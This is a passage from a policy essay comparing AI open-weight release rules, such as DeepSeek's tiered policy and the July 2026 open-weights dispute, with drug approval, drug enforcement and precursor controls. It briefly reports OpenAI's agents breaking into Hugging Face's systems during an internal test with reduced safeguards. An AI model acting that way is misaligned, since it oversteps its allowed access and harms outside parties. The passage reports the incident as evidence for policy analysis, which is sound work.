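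At L2, DeepSeek must prefer protective measures that still work after publication and consider releasing the model in stages, according to *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026). L2 is also the level at which a release would affect Commey's three groups most unequally. A defender with approved access to a leading closed model, or an attacker with a stolen account, already has something better, so the gains would go to defenders without such access and to opportunistic attackers. Under the policy, DeepSeek considers how capable the substitutes are, but a full assessment would also cover who can get them.

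The policy leaves DeepSeek a lot of discretion. The Bulgarian article *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* quotes the company's admission that the red lines rest mainly on expert judgement. DeepSeek has set no fixed numerical limits and has not promised to publish its full analysis of the safety margins. The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from the company's own departments, and can invite outside experts when it sees a need. DeepSeek does separate the staff who evaluate models from those who manage releases.

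It must also state in each new model's documentation which risks it assessed and why it published the model. That would be a clear improvement on recent practice in China. The research firm SemiAnalysis, cited in the Bulgarian article, found published safety results for only 3.6% of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies.

DeepSeek also has a financial interest in the decision, since withholding the weights would protect it from competing hosts, while publishing them would attract users. Outsiders will struggle to tell whether safety or money decided a particular case unless they can see the analysis.

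### Whether the rule can ratchet upwards

When the models DeepSeek compares itself with improve, the first two levels rise. A release that needs special approval in January may count as ordinary in June because a rival has published a stronger model, even though the model being released is just as dangerous.

Suppose experts could score a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks from 0 to 100 and put the red line at 80. The strongest open model scores 50. DeepSeek has a model that scores 52, which makes it L2, and the committee approves its release because 52 is far below 80. A rival with a similar policy then publishes a model that scores 54. After fifteen such releases, each adding two points, the best open model reaches the red line.

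L1 releases can't start this process, because a model weaker than the best open one doesn't raise the maximum. Only an approval at L2 or L3, or a release by a rival with no such rule, can start it. The boundary between L2 and L3 can also move. If the best closed model's score rises from 70 to 85, an open candidate that scores 75 drops from L3 to L2 and no longer needs a documented safety margin.

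The red lines are supposed to stop the climb, since they don't depend on rivals. They work only if the experts can tell how close a model is to crossing one. If their estimate could be off by ten points, a model they score at 75 might already have crossed the line. A careless rival could also publish a model that scores 85. Every later model that scored up to 84 would then be L1, and DeepSeek could publish it after the usual assessment.

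The marginal-risk argument partly supports such a release, because the attackers already have the stronger model. But a weaker model can still add risk if it is easier to use, which a comparison based only on ability would miss. Moonshot recommends a system of at least 64 processors to run Kimi K3. A slightly weaker model that ran on a gaming card would count as L1 and could reach people who cannot run K3 privately.

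DeepSeek's policy contains a partial remedy. 程 reports that each risk estimate must record the model's cumulative contribution to the risk as well as its marginal one. The cumulative figure is useful only if it is measured from a fixed starting point. If DeepSeek compared every candidate with the best open model of December 2026, it would record an increase of 20 points for the tenth release in the example instead of two.

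A threshold set in 2026 and never raised could eventually keep a fairly harmless model from people who need it, because software companies may repair the flaws that made a certain attack ability dangerous. Evidence of better defences would be a good reason to raise the threshold, and a much stronger one than a rival's decision to publish.

### The dispute over open weights in July 2026

The launch of Kimi K3 and talk in Washington of acting against Chinese open models started a public dispute over whom restriction delays. On 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies wanted more scrutiny of open weights. Critics such as David Sacks suspected them of trying to use safety rules against competitors.

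Two days later, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter from the technology industry, urged policymakers to avoid premature restrictions. PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* reports that the letter had 77 signatories when Anthropic replied. Many more had signed by August. The signatories included Nvidia, Google, Meta and, despite the earlier report, OpenAI. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) called Anthropic the most prominent holdout.

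The letter acknowledges that open weights carry risks, including altered copies that are hard to trace. Its main security argument is that criminals will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need comparably capable models to find and fix weaknesses. It adds that closed models can be breached or can fail in ways outsiders don't notice, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

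The argument that restriction mainly hurts defenders is strongest when an attacker already has a substitute. If a hostile state has its own model for finding software flaws, keeping a similar American model private does not remove that ability, but it leaves a small water company with poorer tools. In Commey's model, restriction is then worthwhile only if the misuse and lasting losses it prevents outweigh the protection and other benefits it gives up.

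In the same month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal OpenAI test with reduced safeguards. Hugging Face's security team wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the agents. It first tried commercial hosted models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands. The team finished the work with GLM-5.2, an open model it ran on its own machines, so the sensitive records also stayed inside the company.

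The incident is good evidence that defenders sometimes need a model that nobody else can switch off or filter. It is weaker evidence on whether developers should publish their newest models, since GLM-5.2 was good enough despite being some months behind the best closed ones. Nobody compared GLM-5.2 with a closed model under the same conditions, and Hugging Face didn't name the providers that refused. Hugging Face advised that hosted models keep their safeguards and that security teams have a tested model of their own for work that hosted models reject. Commey adds that such a model need not be public, and that providers could instead offer identified responders an emergency mode.

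In his 27 July statement for Anthropic, Dario Amodei rejects a ban on open weights and calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argues that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing to prevent misuse, because the people likely to misuse them are rarely legitimate American businesses. He and the signatories agree that such a ban would delay the wrong people.

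He also proposes keeping powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China, acting against large-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release. The first two measures are mainly meant to stop authoritarian governments from overtaking the United States, but they could also slow the arrival of substitutes. In the formula for a one-year window, halving the attackers' rate from 0.95 to 0.475 raises the defenders' chance from 0.70 to 0.80. Doubling the defenders' speed instead raises it to 0.84, so if both changes were equally feasible, faster repairs would help at least as much.

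Amodei disagrees with the letter's claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. His best example is biology, where a sufficiently capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years. If defenders need two years on average and attackers 13 months, the formula gives defenders a 26% chance of acting in time with a one-year window and at most 34% with an unlimited one. A short head start would help defenders little in that case, and it would be better to keep the capability out of published weights altogether.

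The letter's argument is stronger for software. A company can search its own code before attackers see it, and a single repair can protect every customer who installs it. But this advantage depends on how quickly customers update, and small organisations are often slow. The letter contains no evidence on how fast defenders would turn open models into working protection. Amodei presents his view of biology as a worry that tests should settle.

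Both sides have money at stake, including the signatories that host open models. Commey points out that a closed developer profits from restriction whether or not it improves security, while a company that publishes weights may gain customers and leave others to bear the harm from misuse.

The two proposals differ in practice over what should trigger a restriction. The letter calls for protections tied to real and demonstrated harms. Waiting for demonstrated harm can work for a hosted model, but it is too late for published weights. Amodei's tests would trigger restrictions early enough if they could detect the danger and applied to every developer. He accepts that the tests would have to apply globally, including in China, and thinks this may be possible for biological weapons because China would also be at risk.

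## How medicines differ

Amodei's proposal that every developer test a capable model before release would treat AI a little like medicine. American companies can't sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it. The costs are similar too, since developing a medicine is expensive and making another pill is usually cheap. But a medicine keeps its price for much longer than a model does, and it reaches people through factories, doctors and pharmacies that a regulator can inspect.

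### How a medicine gets its price

A company with a promising molecule tests it on animals and then on people, first for basic safety and then to see whether it works. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, estimates that the work needed to convince the FDA costs about $1 billion, according to Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI*. Published estimates vary widely, partly because researchers count the cost of failed drugs differently.

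Patents and regulatory exclusivity help the company recover this money. A patent lasts 20 years from the application, but companies usually apply before the trials, which take up part of the term. Under regulatory exclusivity, which is separate from the patent, the FDA generally won't accept an application for a generic copy of a drug with a new active ingredient until five years after it approved the original.

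Suppose the trials cost $1 billion, the medicine has ten protected years on the market, and 100,000 people take it each year. The company has to recover $1,000 per patient per year, plus perhaps $50 for manufacturing. It breaks even at $1,050 but can charge $5,000 if insurers will pay that much.

A doctor chooses the medicine and an insurer usually pays most of the bill, so patients have little reason to compare prices. Insurers bargain by threatening to stop covering a medicine. This threat works best if another medicine treats the same condition.

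Once the protection ends, other companies can sell generics without repeating the trials. They only have to show that their version contains the same active ingredient and delivers it to the body in the same way. The first company to challenge a patent can get 180 days without competition from later generic applicants. Pharmacists can often supply a generic even when the doctor wrote the brand name, so sales shift quickly to generics. Generics filled an estimated 91% of American prescriptions in 2022, according to *Analysis of New Generic Markets* (2025) by ASPE, the US health department's policy research office.

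### What each additional maker does to the price

The FDA's best-known figures on generic prices come from Conrad and Lutter's *Generic Competition and Drug Prices* (2019). They studied medicines sold through retail pharmacies whose first generic appeared between 2015 and 2017. They excluded some, such as those with no earlier brand price to compare, which left 181. For each month they divided the average generic price by the brand's price in the three months before the first generic, then grouped the results by the number of generic makers. They did this once with the prices manufacturers reported to the government and once with pharmacies' invoices.

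The table shows the median cost of a generic for every $100 the brand used to cost. Each observation is one product in one month.

| Generic makers | Manufacturers' prices | Pharmacy invoices | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $61.40 | $69.60 | 1,231 |
| 2 | $46.50 | $56.20 | 1,015 |
| 3 | $32.20 | $44.70 | 482 |
| 4 | $21.20 | $26.80 | 267 |
| 5 | $14.40 | $15.20 | 170 |
| 6 | $6.10 | $9.90 | 86 |
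| 10 or more | $1.00 | $2.20 | 207 |

Manufacturers' prices fell 39% with one generic maker, 54% with two and 79% with four. The study's headline figure is a fall of over 95% with six or more makers, but with exactly six, manufacturers' prices fell 94% and invoice prices fell 90%. Invoice prices fell less mainly because wholesalers add about 19% to the price of generics and only 1% to the price of brands.

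These figures probably overstate how much an additional maker lowers prices. Popular medicines attract more makers, so the medicines differ from row to row along with the number of competitors. The study also leaves out most of the rebates that brand companies pay to insurers and their agents. ASPE cites an average brand rebate of 17.5% in 2014 in Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans. A rebate of that size would reduce the brand price from $100 to $82.50, so the fall with one generic maker would be 26% instead of 39%. With six makers it would still be 93%.

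ASPE avoids the first problem by comparing each medicine's prices at times when it had different numbers of sellers. It used Medicare data to follow 446 medicines for three years after their first generics, which arrived between 2007 and 2019. Prices fell about 20% with three sellers and 70% to 80% with ten or more. For the most recent group, the second seller made no clear difference to prices.

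The gap between the two studies is large. Medicare's prices include what pharmacies and wholesalers keep, which may hide some of the competition among makers. ASPE also counts companies that only repackage a medicine, and these probably compete less on price. The earlier studies that ASPE reviews mostly found that prices fell 15% to 40% with three to five sellers, so the FDA's figures are near the top of the range. All of the studies found that prices fall as sellers enter.

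Many medicines never attract more than a few sellers. In ASPE's data, 60% of medicines had fewer than 5,000 Medicare users a month, and these averaged about three sellers, compared with nearly ten for the most widely used medicines. A treatment for a rare condition can therefore stay expensive long after its patent expires.

### The two price paths compared

The main estimates for AI are that the cost of reaching a given test score falls roughly 5- to 13-fold a year. A 13-fold fall is a 92% drop, about as much as a medicine's price falls in the FDA's data when six companies make generic versions. Even at 5-fold a year, a capability that cost $1,000 at launch would cost $40 two years later, when a typical new medicine still has most of its protection from generic competition left.

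In both markets, buyers save mainly by switching to an open model or a generic. Most closed models keep their launch price, and a brand-name medicine can stay expensive after generics arrive. An open model costs 85% to 91% less than a closed one with the same score, which is similar to the saving on a medicine with five or six generic makers.

Many open models have only one host, so competition among hosts can't explain the whole saving. A medicine with one generic maker costs only about 39% less than the brand did. That maker has to undercut only the brand, whereas a lone host also competes with dozens of other models. The host may also know that a rival could download the same weights and start selling next week.

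### Why models lose their price advantage sooner

A patent on a molecule stops other companies from selling it, even if they discovered it independently. Copyright and trade-secret law may protect a particular AI model's code and weights, but nobody can own a capability such as finding flaws in software. A drug patent doesn't stop a rival from selling a different molecule for the same disease, and competition between AI developers is more like that than like generic manufacturers selling copies of the same drug.

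A short head start makes it harder to recover the cost of training. The developer in the earlier example, which spent $300 million on training, breaks even at $4 per million tokens if it sells 100 trillion tokens over a year without competition. If a rival forces the price down to the $1 serving cost after four months, the developer can sell only about 33 trillion tokens before then, and must charge $10 per million to break even.

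American law can extend a drug patent by up to five years to make up for time spent on trials and review. An AI developer gets no such compensation for waiting. If it has a four-month lead and must wait three months for permission while its rivals don't have to, it loses most of that lead.

Sellers of copies also enter the market faster in AI than in medicine. Jamjoom, Almutairi and colleagues (2024) found that generic drugs reached American pharmacies on average 8.4 months after FDA approval. A host with suitable machines can sell access to an open model on the day its developer publishes the weights, because it doesn't have to prepare a factory or prove that its copy is equivalent to the original.

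A generic is the same medicine at a lower price, and doctors learn more about its side effects each year. AI models, by contrast, get better as prices fall. A cheaper substitute for a dangerous model may therefore be more dangerous, and test results for the old model may not apply to it.

AI users also usually choose the product and pay for it themselves, although an employer may pay for what an employee chooses, and subscribers often pay nothing extra for another question. This makes users more sensitive to price than patients are. It also means that someone who wants a model for extortion doesn't face the equivalent of a doctor who can refuse to prescribe a medicine or an insurer who can refuse to pay for it.

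Making a generic medicine takes ingredients, a factory and a way to ship the product, all of which an inspector can find, while copying a model takes only storage and a connection. Conrad and Lutter warn that very low generic prices may sometimes be linked to shortages, because a medicine runs out when its makers stop producing it. Published weights can't run out this way because anyone with a copy can make more, but that also means a regulator can't end the supply by closing a factory.

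### Controls on medicines and their AI counterparts

Regulators control medicines at several points between the laboratory and the patient.

| Control | What makes it enforceable | Nearest counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before sale | Pharmacies, doctors and insurers mostly deal only in approved medicines | Permission to release or host a model |
| Prescription | Doctors and pharmacists can lose their licences | A check of the user's identity and purpose |
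| Restricted distribution | A few certified pharmacies hold the stock | Tiered access programmes |
| Production quotas | Registered factories account for their materials | Limits on chips or computing |

Insurance does much to enforce drug approval. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call the insurance market a de facto regulator, because patients who want their insurer to pay must use a recognised provider and a medicine on an official list. Drug companies also have their own reason to comply, because they earn most from their newest products and so need the regulator's goodwill for the next application. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) contrasts this with AI, where rich companies can treat fines as a budget item.

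The second incentive could also work on closed developers, which depend on selling their latest models too. It would work less well on a foreign developer that gives its weights away and doesn't need the American market. The first incentive has no close equivalent for AI yet, though companies' insurers or auditors could start to require approved models.

A prescription medicine needs approval from a trained person other than the seller, who can lose their licence. In AI access programmes, the company that sells the model also decides who should have it. Security testers have professional certificates, which Anthropic accepts as evidence, but a tester who loses one can generally keep working. Doctors also judge the risk to a patient who has agreed to take the medicine, whereas most of the harm from misuse of a model falls on people who never agreed to the risk.

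For some medicines the FDA requires a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS), which can limit who may prescribe, dispense or receive them. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects around 1960, but it treats a blood cancer and a complication of leprosy. The United States has allowed it since 1998 under strict conditions. Doctors and pharmacies must be certified, and patients must enrol. Patients who could become pregnant need a negative pregnancy test before they receive the drug, and no patient gets more than 28 days' supply at a time.

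Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes for vetted users come closest to a REMS. They allow closer monitoring, because a provider can check every request, while nobody watches what a patient does with pills at home. But sharing is harder to limit. A patient who passes on a pill no longer has it, whereas a user who gets a working attack tool from a model can keep it and give copies to any number of people.

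Restricted distribution can also serve the gatekeeper's commercial interests. Generic makers need samples of the original medicine to prove that theirs is equivalent, and some brand companies cited their REMS as a reason to refuse to supply them. In 2019 Congress gave generic makers a right to sue for samples. AI developers that sell their own security products could similarly use safety grounds to exclude competitors, and a refused applicant has no comparable right to sue.

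Production quotas apply to controlled medicines with a high risk of abuse, such as oxycodone and amphetamine. The Drug Enforcement Administration sets a national total each year and divides it among registered manufacturers. The quotas are feasible because there are few factories and their output can be weighed. If a quota is too low, patients go without treatment.

A quota on tokens would hardly affect misuse. The extortionist in the earlier example needs 20 million tokens, about one three-millionth of what OpenRouter handled in a single week of July 2026. Tokens are also less uniform than a drug such as oxycodone, since the same number can produce an attack or a repair. Limits on chips are closer to a workable quota, though not for small models.

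### The proposal for an FDA for AI

In 2023 the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus told Congress that AI needed an agency like the FDA to weigh the risks and benefits of large-scale deployment. Hinton made a similar proposal in October 2026. According to Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'*, he wants companies to give an independent authority good statistical evidence that a model does more good than harm. He compares releasing models and suing afterwards to what happened with thalidomide. The comparison has some merit, because companies sold thalidomide in many countries while an FDA reviewer was still asking for more evidence, and most Americans never had access to it.

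Supporters also want someone other than the developer to control the tests. Hatheway (2026) writes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that drug companies run their trials under FDA rules, while AI companies largely test their own models in private. She adds that a government review isn't real oversight if it can't block a release.

Other proposals borrow from the regulation of stockbroking and aviation. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested an industry-funded body modelled on the one that polices American stockbrokers. Developers would at first submit models for testing voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Passing the tests could later become a condition for deployment in the United States, for both open and closed models. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* notes that Hassabis doesn't explain how such a body would compel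 Chinese developers to take part. Amodei would let a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation block models.

Carpenter and Ezell ask whether the conditions that make drug approval work also hold for AI. They define approval regulation as a system in which a regulator requires tests and uses the results to decide whether a company may go ahead. Such a system needs a clearly defined product, known companies, ways to measure the risk, and a way to detect when a company breaks the rules.

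A medicine is a fixed molecule in a stated dose, and the FDA approves it for a stated use. Every patient in a trial takes the same thing, so the regulator can combine their results. A general-purpose model has no short list of uses, and users can change it after approval by training it further or connecting it to new software. It is unclear how large a change would require another approval. A program that only reads X-rays is much easier to approve, and the FDA already clears such programs as medical devices.

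The risks of an AI model are also harder to measure than those of a medicine. Researchers have studied liver damage from medicines for decades and know what to look for. If none of 3,000 patients in a trial develops liver failure, statisticians can be about 95% confident that the true rate in similar patients is below 1 in 1,000 (the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of patients). They can't draw a similar conclusion from 3,000 harmless answers by a model, because an attacker searches for the one request that gets past the safeguards and can then share it.

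Testers who play the attacker reduce this problem, but they mostly try attacks they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare them with the financial regulators whose stress tests before 2008 didn't include a large enough fall in house prices.

Drug regulators also often approve medicines on indirect evidence, such as tumours shrinking rather than patients living longer. A simulated cyberattack is similarly indirect evidence of real harm. But doctors can later check whether patients whose tumours shrank lived longer, while nobody has yet shown how well a score on a simulated attack predicts real damage.

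Even drug regulators have trouble with follow-up after approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of medicines approved in 2008. It found that five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to carry out further studies. AI regulators would depend even more on such follow-up, because models change faster and the tests before release are weaker.

A separate objection is that FDA-style approval would be too slow for AI. An analyst told Sky News Arabia's *"FDA" للذكاء الاصطناعي.. هل هي فكرة قابلة للتطبيق؟* that a medicine takes ten years to reach patients, while a model is out of date in six months, and that only large companies could afford a billion-dollar approval. The difference in speed is a strong argument against copying the FDA's timetable, but few proposals do. Hassabis's 30-day review would take up about a quarter of the four-month lag between closed and open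 models. A year-long review, roughly what the FDA aims for with a standard application, would last three times as long as the lag.

The Cato Institute opposes FDA-style approval for AI because it expects political favouritism and industry influence over the regulator. It still considers the FDA's process better than the White House's handling of Fable 5, which it calls a "licensing system in disguise". The FDA must decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks, and a company can challenge its decisions. On this view, rejecting an FDA for AI might not leave companies any freer if informal control took its place.

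Carpenter and Ezell think the conditions for an approval system may not exist yet, but they don't rule one out. American drug law took decades to develop. The 1906 law let the government act against medicines only after they were on sale. Review before sale came in the 1930s, and proof that a medicine works became compulsory in 1962. European regulators later moved towards the stricter American standards, which is some evidence that countries don't always compete to have the weakest rules. But a gradual approach works only if society can survive its early mistakes, and Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that with the worst AI risks it might not.

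### Approving services instead of models

Many of these problems are smaller if the regulator approves a hosted service instead of a model. The approval would cover one version of the model together with its filters, its rules for admitting users and the company that runs it. Carpenter and Ezell discuss approving the companies that deploy models, alongside or instead of the developers.

Such a service is much closer to a fixed product. The regulator would know who runs it, could inspect its records and could order the company to withdraw it. The company would need new approval if it replaced the model or weakened a filter. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share an underlying model, but one refuses far more than the other, and a regulator that looked only at the model would have to treat them alike.

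Approval of services could be expensive for open models. If 20 hosts each had to spend $10 million testing the same weights, the total would be $200 million, and most hosts would probably stop offering the model. Under a cheaper system modelled on generic drugs, the first host or the developer could pay for full tests, and every later host would only have to prove that it runs the same weights with equivalent safeguards. Carpenter and Ezell warn that companies that deploy a model often know less about it than its developer does. Published weights reduce this problem, though hosts may still lack information about the training data.

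Private copies, stolen weights and foreign hosts would remain outside the system, much as illegal drug dealers operate outside pharmacies. Requiring approval for services would therefore be most effective at controlling capabilities that exist only in closed models, and it would become less effective each month as open models caught up.

Requiring approval only at release would also miss the developer's own use of a model before then. An unapproved medicine on a laboratory shelf poses little danger to the public, but an unreleased AI model can do harm. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. Drug law covers the equivalent stage, because a company needs the FDA's permission before it first gives an experimental medicine to people. Carpenter and Ezell raise the possibility of requiring approval for large training runs or for the data centres that hold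 the models. That would bring internal use under supervision, but the regulator would have to decide before anyone could test the finished model.

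## How other controlled goods differ

Governments have more control over medicines than over goods that people sell on the street, buy in a hardware shop or copy from a website. They have still tried to restrict illegal drugs, the chemicals used in home-made explosives, and encryption software.

### How risk enters the price of an illegal drug

In their 1986 essay *Risks and Prices*, the drug-policy researchers Peter Reuter and Mark Kleiman argued that drug dealers charge for the risks they take, much as deep-sea divers earn more than people who do similar work on land. A dealer may go to prison or be attacked by another criminal, and he will stay in business only if the price makes up for those risks.

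*How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices* (Caulkins and Reuter, 2010) compares enforcement to a tax. If police seize a third of all shipments, traffickers have to send 1.5 kilograms for every kilogram that reaches customers, and they add the cost of the lost half-kilogram to the price. Smuggling a kilogram of cocaine from Bogotá to Miami added about $13,500 to its price, while a courier company would carry a kilogram of a legal product along that route for less than $50.

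The table shows what made up the retail price of cocaine in 1990.

| Component | Share of the retail price |
|---|---|
| Compensation for the risk of violence | 33% |
| Compensation for the risk of prison | 24% |
| Street dealers' time | 13% |
| Importing | 12% |
| Seized drugs and assets | 8% to 11% |
| Everything else, including 1% for the drug itself in Colombia | 8% to 10% |

The figure for violence comes from Washington in the late 1980s, when the cocaine market was near its peak, so it may be too high for other times and places. Illegality also doesn't explain the whole gap between cocaine's price in Colombia and its street price in the United States, because legal goods have transport and retail costs too.

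How much a seller's risk adds to the price depends on how much he sells:

risk charge per gram = payment he demands for a year's risk / grams he sells in a year

In an example from Caulkins and Reuter, a smuggler wants $5 million a year for his risk and handles 500 kilograms, which comes to $10 a gram. A street dealer wants $50,000 but sells only half a kilogram, so he has to charge $100 a gram.

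Someone who sells a file can spread the risk over many more sales than a drug dealer can. Suppose a person wants $1 million for the risk of leaking a closed model's weights. Ten buyers would have to pay $100,000 each, but 100,000 buyers would pay only $10 each. Buyers can also give copies away, so the price would soon fall to zero. A broker who sells accounts on a hosted model is more like a drug dealer, because the broker needs a new account whenever the provider closes one. Penalties can therefore keep the price of black-market accounts high, but they have little effect on the price of weights already in circulation.

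More enforcement doesn't always raise prices. A cocaine seller's risk of prison was probably more than five times as high in 2005 as in 1985, yet the price of cocaine had fallen by three quarters. Caulkins and Reuter conclude that prohibition with modest enforcement achieves most of the possible effect on price, and that extra enforcement adds little once a mass market exists. They think enforcement works better at preventing such a market from forming, though this is hard to test. If the same is true of AI, governments have the most to gain by acting before anyone publishes weights with a dangerous capability.

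Researchers also disagree about how much a higher cost early in the supply chain raises the final price. Suppose heroin costs $50,000 a kilogram at the border and $500,000 on the street, and better border controls raise the border price to $75,000. If dealers pass on only the extra $25,000, the street price rises 5%. If their other costs rise in proportion to the drug's value, for instance because theft becomes more tempting, the street price could rise 50%.

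The smaller effect is more plausible for AI. In the earlier example, renting machines to run an open model made up $300 of the extortionist's $900 full cost. If a chip shortage doubled the rent, his full cost would rise by a third, to $1,200, because the other $600, for his time, hired help and risk, would stay the same.

### The methamphetamine shortage of 1995

Methamphetamine is a synthetic stimulant that a small laboratory can make, but its main chemical ingredients, or precursors, are ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, which come from large industrial plants. In May 1995 the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) shut down two suppliers that appear to have provided more than half of the precursors used for American methamphetamine.

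Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, compared the market and its effects on health and crime before and after the shutdown. The disruption was large, and its date and cause were known. By contrast, researchers studying ordinary policing often can't tell whether arrests changed the price or a growing market led to more arrests.

The price of methamphetamine tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Even at a constant price, that fall in purity would make each pure gram 4.5 times as expensive. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell 50%, admissions for treatment fell 35%, and use among people under arrest fell 55%. There was no sign of a substantial drop in property or violent crime.

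The price returned to its old level within four months of its peak. Purity, admissions and arrests took longer, but were close to their earlier levels within 18 months. The shortage was so brief that most of it does not show in yearly averages. In Caulkins and Reuter's figures, the price of a pure gram rose only 59% between 1994 and 1995.

The study has no comparison group of unaffected states, so something else could have contributed to the changes. But it is hard to think of another event that would cut purity so sharply within months and whose effect would then fade.

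Producers recovered by finding other sources of precursors. In *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013) describe how producers responded to successive laws by switching to whatever was still unregulated. Congress controlled bulk powder in 1988 but not tablets, and when it tightened the rules on tablets in 1996, it exempted cold medicines in blister packs. According to testimony to the U.S. Sentencing Commission (2025), methamphetamine samples that the DEA tested in 2022 were 96.6% pure on average, more than before the shutdown. Those samples came mostly from large seizures, and recent street samples in Los Angeles averaged 58%.

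A shortage lasts about as long as suppliers or customers take to find a substitute. For a dangerous AI capability, it lasts until another developer offers the capability without effective safeguards. If Anthropic's comparisons were right, the June 2026 order against Fable 5 caused no shortage.

Even a brief drug shortage can be worth creating. Caulkins and Reuter point out that a few months of fewer overdoses saves lives, and that some young people may pass the age at which they would have started using the drug. In computer security the benefit can last longer, because flaws that defenders fix during a delay stay fixed when attackers catch up.

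A longer drug shortage may have begun in 2023. *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?* reports that annual American deaths from synthetic opioids, mainly fentanyl, peaked at 76,000 that year and that the rate had fallen by more than a third by the end of 2024. The paper suggests that a major supply disruption contributed to the fall, and Bloomberg's *US Overdose Deaths Drop as Fentanyl Supply Weakens, Study Finds* (2026) describes a likely link to tighter Chinese controls on precursors. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) adds that deaths in Canada started falling around the same time, despite its very different drug policies.

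The parallel with Canada is good evidence for a common cause, but it doesn't show that Chinese policy was that cause. Filter's *The Problem With Crediting the Drop in Fentanyl OD to Supply Reduction* mentions other explanations, including the work of harm-reduction groups and the deaths of many of the people at highest risk. If Chinese controls were responsible, they worked for longer than the 1995 shutdown did because they affected a source that traffickers in both countries relied on. China's proposed export licences for AI weights would apply at a similar point.

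### Checking who buys explosives precursors

Many chemicals used in home-made bombs are also used in cleaning, gardening or hobbies. *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), which has applied since February 2021, therefore restricts who can buy the riskiest products and leaves most other sales alone.

| Product and buyer | What the rule requires |
|---|---|
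| Restricted chemical below its concentration limit, any buyer | No licence or identity check |
| Restricted chemical above its limit, member of the public | A ban on sale, or a licence where the country offers one |
| Restricted chemical above its limit, business or professional user | Proof of identity, trade and intended use |
| Other listed chemicals, any buyer | No licence, but sellers must report suspicious purchases |

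The limit for hydrogen peroxide, which people use as a disinfectant and bleach, is 12%, but a country can license individuals to buy it at up to 35%. Before granting a licence, officials consider whether the applicant has a legitimate need or a criminal record, and whether a weaker product would do. Members of the public cannot get a licence for some other chemicals.

Sellers keep records of their checks on professional buyers for 18 months. Both sellers and online marketplaces must report a suspicious purchase of any listed chemical, restricted or not, within 24 hours. Warning signs include a customer who can't explain what the product is for, wants an unusual amount or insists on paying a large sum in cash.

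There is little evidence on how well this works. The European Union adopted the regulation partly because its 2013 rules had not done enough to keep precursors away from criminals. In June 2020 the European Commission set up a programme to monitor the new regulation's results. The regulation's effect on attacks will be hard to isolate, because bombings are rare and planners don't reveal which purchases they gave up on. A rise in reports is also ambiguous, since it could mean that more people are plotting or that shopkeepers are paying more attention.

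Better evidence on buyer checks comes from American laws on cold medicines. Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states restricted sales of medicines that contain methamphetamine precursors. Most of them made buyers show identification and limited how much each person could buy, and many required shops to keep a logbook. Because the states acted at different times, Dobkin and his co-authors could compare states that already had a law with states that did not.

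The laws cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36% and domestic production by about 25%. But the drug's price didn't rise, and neither workplace drug tests nor hospital tests showed a significant change in use. Imports from Mexico grew around the same time and probably replaced the lost production. Dobkin and colleagues still consider the laws a success for closing so many laboratories, which are dangerous and leave toxic waste.

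Small producers also supplied much of the methamphetamine market in the Czech Republic. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* found that regulation there did not necessarily reduce poisonings, and that organised crime became more involved.

These results don't carry over directly to explosives. Methamphetamine has many regular customers, so smugglers can make a living by replacing what local laboratories produced. Someone planning a single bombing usually makes the explosive himself and has no similar network of smugglers to supply him. Buyer checks may therefore work better against him, but the case for them rests more on this reasoning than on measured results.

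The rules cost ordinary buyers little. A seller can rely on one check for a year if the customer's orders don't change much. If the check takes $10 of staff time and a cleaning company buys 2,000 litres of strong hydrogen peroxide a year, the rule adds half a cent per litre. A household that buys a weak solution pays nothing extra. The rules mainly burden people such as model-aircraft enthusiasts, whose fuel may contain enough of a restricted chemical to require a licence.

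### Which AI inputs sellers could check

This kind of rule works best when dangerous use requires a physical product, harmless users can mostly manage with a weaker version, and a few sellers can spot unusual orders. Large AI processors fit these conditions fairly well. Few companies make them, and training a leading model takes thousands, while ordinary customers can keep buying gaming cards without a check. But a processor lasts for years, unlike the chemicals used up in making a bomb, and its owner can resell it or let a stranger use it over the internet, so checking only the first buyer is not enough.

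Companies that rent out computing power can check customers throughout the rental. Renting 10,000 processors for 90 days at $2.50 an hour each costs $54 million, and a provider would notice an order that large as easily as a shopkeeper would notice a request for a tonne of fertiliser. Renting the three servers needed to run Kimi K3 for a day costs $1,440 and looks like ordinary business. Requiring providers to report unusual orders could therefore expose an attempt to train a powerful model, but it would rarely expose someone using such a model for an attack.

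Synthetic DNA, which specialised companies make to order, is one of the most useful inputs to control for preventing biological weapons. Many of these companies compare orders with the genetic sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. The checks vary between companies and countries, and desktop machines that make DNA could let some users avoid them. Still, a supplier can refuse a dangerous order whether the customer got instructions from a closed model, an open model or a textbook.

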